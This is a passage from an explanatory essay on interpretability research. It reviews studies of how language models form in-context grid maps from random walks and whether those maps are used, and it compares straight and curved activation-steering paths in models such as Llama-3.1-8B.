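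Park and colleagues compared the model with two simple versions of this strategy. One always succeeds once a word has appeared in the text, and the other needs the word to have appeared twice. If a text draws l words at random from a set of n, the probability that a given word has appeared at least once is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

For a grid of 25 words, the probability that a given word has appeared at least once after 50 words is about 0.87, and the probability that it has appeared at least twice is about 0.60. The model's accuracy followed neither curve, improving slowly at first and then much faster. This rules out perfect copying after one or two examples, but a model that needed more examples, or became better at copying as the text grew, might produce a similar pattern.

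In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) ran another test of copying on Gemma-2-27B, using a grid of 36 words. On five-word walks that had not appeared in the text, the model gave higher scores to neighbours than to other words. Inserting the same five-word walk near the beginning of the text made very little difference. They conclude that the model uses what it has learned about the grid and does not rely only on copying.

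The test rules out copying of long sequences more convincingly than copying of pairs. A grid of this size has only 60 pairs of neighbours, so a walk of 1,024 words includes each pair about 17 times on average. A model that copied pairs would gain little from seeing one of them again. The model could therefore predict the next word correctly even if the grid played no part in the prediction.

Hosseini and colleagues mainly studied a different relation, the straightness of the path of activations from one token to the next. If v₁ is the offset from the first activation to the second and v₂ the offset from the second to the third, the curvature is the angle between v₁ and v₂. The curvature is zero for the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and 90 degrees for (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1). "Straightening" is the average curvature in the first layer minus the average in a later one. The idea is that a straight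 path makes the next activation easier to predict, because the model could continue in the same direction.

In the grid walks, paths were straighter and predictions were better when the context was longer. Across five context lengths, straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the model's scores for correct neighbours. But in tasks where the model had to learn a rule from a few questions and answers, straightening appeared only in parts of the text with an explicit structure, such as a repeated template, and did not correlate with whether the model could solve the task. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models use different strategies for different kinds of context. Nobody altered the curvature in these comparisons, so even the correlation in the grid walks does not show that later layers respond to curvature.

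### Using the grid for something else

Lepori and colleagues asked whether a model that has formed a grid can use it for more than continuing the walk. They treat inertness as relative to context, so the same grid could be active in one task and inert in another. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The maps were square grids or lines of 16 or 25 words, and all four models' activations came to reflect them.

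The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared in a conversation. In the "prefilled" condition, the walk began the model's own reply, so the model could continue it directly. In the "instruction" condition, the walk was part of the user's message and the model had to give the next word in a separate reply, so a few formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer.

The models reliably named a neighbour in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition, even after longer walks. Their activations during the walk matched the map about equally well in both conditions, and very slightly better in the instruction condition, so a worse map cannot explain the difference. The simple strategy of copying pairs could explain it, because copying may work best when the last word of the walk comes immediately before the answer.

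The second experiment, called adaptive world modeling, makes copying less useful. After the walk, the model sees several examples of a rule and has to apply it to a new word. A one-step rule might link each word to the one directly below it, and a two-step rule to the one two squares down. The two words in a two-step example are never next to each other in the walk, so a record of neighbouring pairs doesn't contain the answer. The larger grid also has a rule that links each word to the one two squares down and one across.

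All four open models did poorly. Their best results on grids were about 40%, on the 4-by-4 grid with the one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, a model that picked one of a word's observed neighbours at random would score 33.3%, so 40% is only slightly better. Picking observed neighbours could not produce the two-step result, which suggests that the models could make some use of the grid. However, words two squares apart sometimes occur two words apart in the walk, which could also help.

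A model might fail because it cannot work out the rule. To check this, Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt. This usually raised accuracy a lot, and some models scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid with both rules. For those models at least, the main difficulty was getting the map from the walk to the point where they needed it.

The activations in the examples support this explanation. Activations for the same words matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than during the walk. The map may therefore have partly disappeared by the time the examples began, and the models may have failed to recover it from the earlier activations, rather than failing to use an intact map. Neither longer walks nor three complete rounds of walk and examples before the question helped.

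Lepori and colleagues also tested four closed models that write out their reasoning before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. They did better than the open models, especially on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often recognised a grid of the right size, but sometimes failed even with lenient marking. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The four models' activations are not public, and the models could have worked out the map in their written reasoning instead of in the geometry of their activations.

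Lepori and colleagues directly measured the geometry of the open models' activations and the accuracy of all the models' answers, and inferred from the two together that the grids are "largely inert". They did not change any activations, so they could not observe whether changing the grid would change the answers. A model that scores 40% might use its grid badly, use it for only some words, or use something else. The study provides strong evidence that having the grid is not enough to do the task, but weaker evidence that the grid has no influence at all.

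### Moving along the map

Several studies from 2026 intervene on this kind of geometry by moving an activation along a curved path. Steering a model usually means adding a fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. If the model's ordinary activations lie on a curve, the activation ends up off the curve.

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced round a circle of radius 1, and a researcher moves an activation from Monday to Thursday. Halfway round the arc, the activation is 0.45 units from both Tuesday and Wednesday and 2 units from Saturday. Halfway along the straight line, it is 0.81 units from Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.22 from Saturday. The midpoint of the line is near the centre of the circle, so it is only a little closer to some days than to others.

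Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer in a late layer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model assigned to the days.

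Moving an activation along the first curve shifted probability from each day to the next in order, while moving it in a straight line made probability jump between days that were not next to each other. The outputs' total deviation from the model's ordinary outputs was 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one. On average across days, months, letters and ages, the curved path did 2.8 times better.

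They then did the reverse, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For days of the week, the activations they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42). The match was weaker for ages (R² of 0.47 against 0.24).

Other methods have given similar results. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a language model between predictions that followed bell curves centred on 300 and 700. A straight path made the predictions much too spread out by the time their average reached 500, while a path along the curved surface kept their shape. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that curved interventions worked better than straight ones in models with up to 4 billion parameters, particularly where the activations curved most. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), Oozeer, Raval and colleagues developed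 a way to find curved paths without first averaging the activations for each labelled answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues also applied their method to the grids of Park and colleagues, which bears directly on whether those grids affect the model's predictions. On a 5-by-5 grid, they fitted a curved surface to the activations at the last word of the walk. Moving an activation along one dimension of this surface shifted the model's predictions smoothly across the grid in one direction and barely changed their position in the other. Moving the activation in a straight line again made the predictions jump.

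So an activation's position on the grid can affect the next prediction. This is compatible with the results of Lepori and colleagues, whose models also did well when they could continue the walk immediately. The grid may influence the next word but be of little use a few tokens later, when the model has to apply a rule.

Each steering experiment replaces a single activation. As with the bee dance, orderly effects do not require a comparison, so these experiments do not show that the model compares two positions on the grid. The published interventions on both the grid and the map of cities move one activation without also moving a second to keep the relation between them the same.
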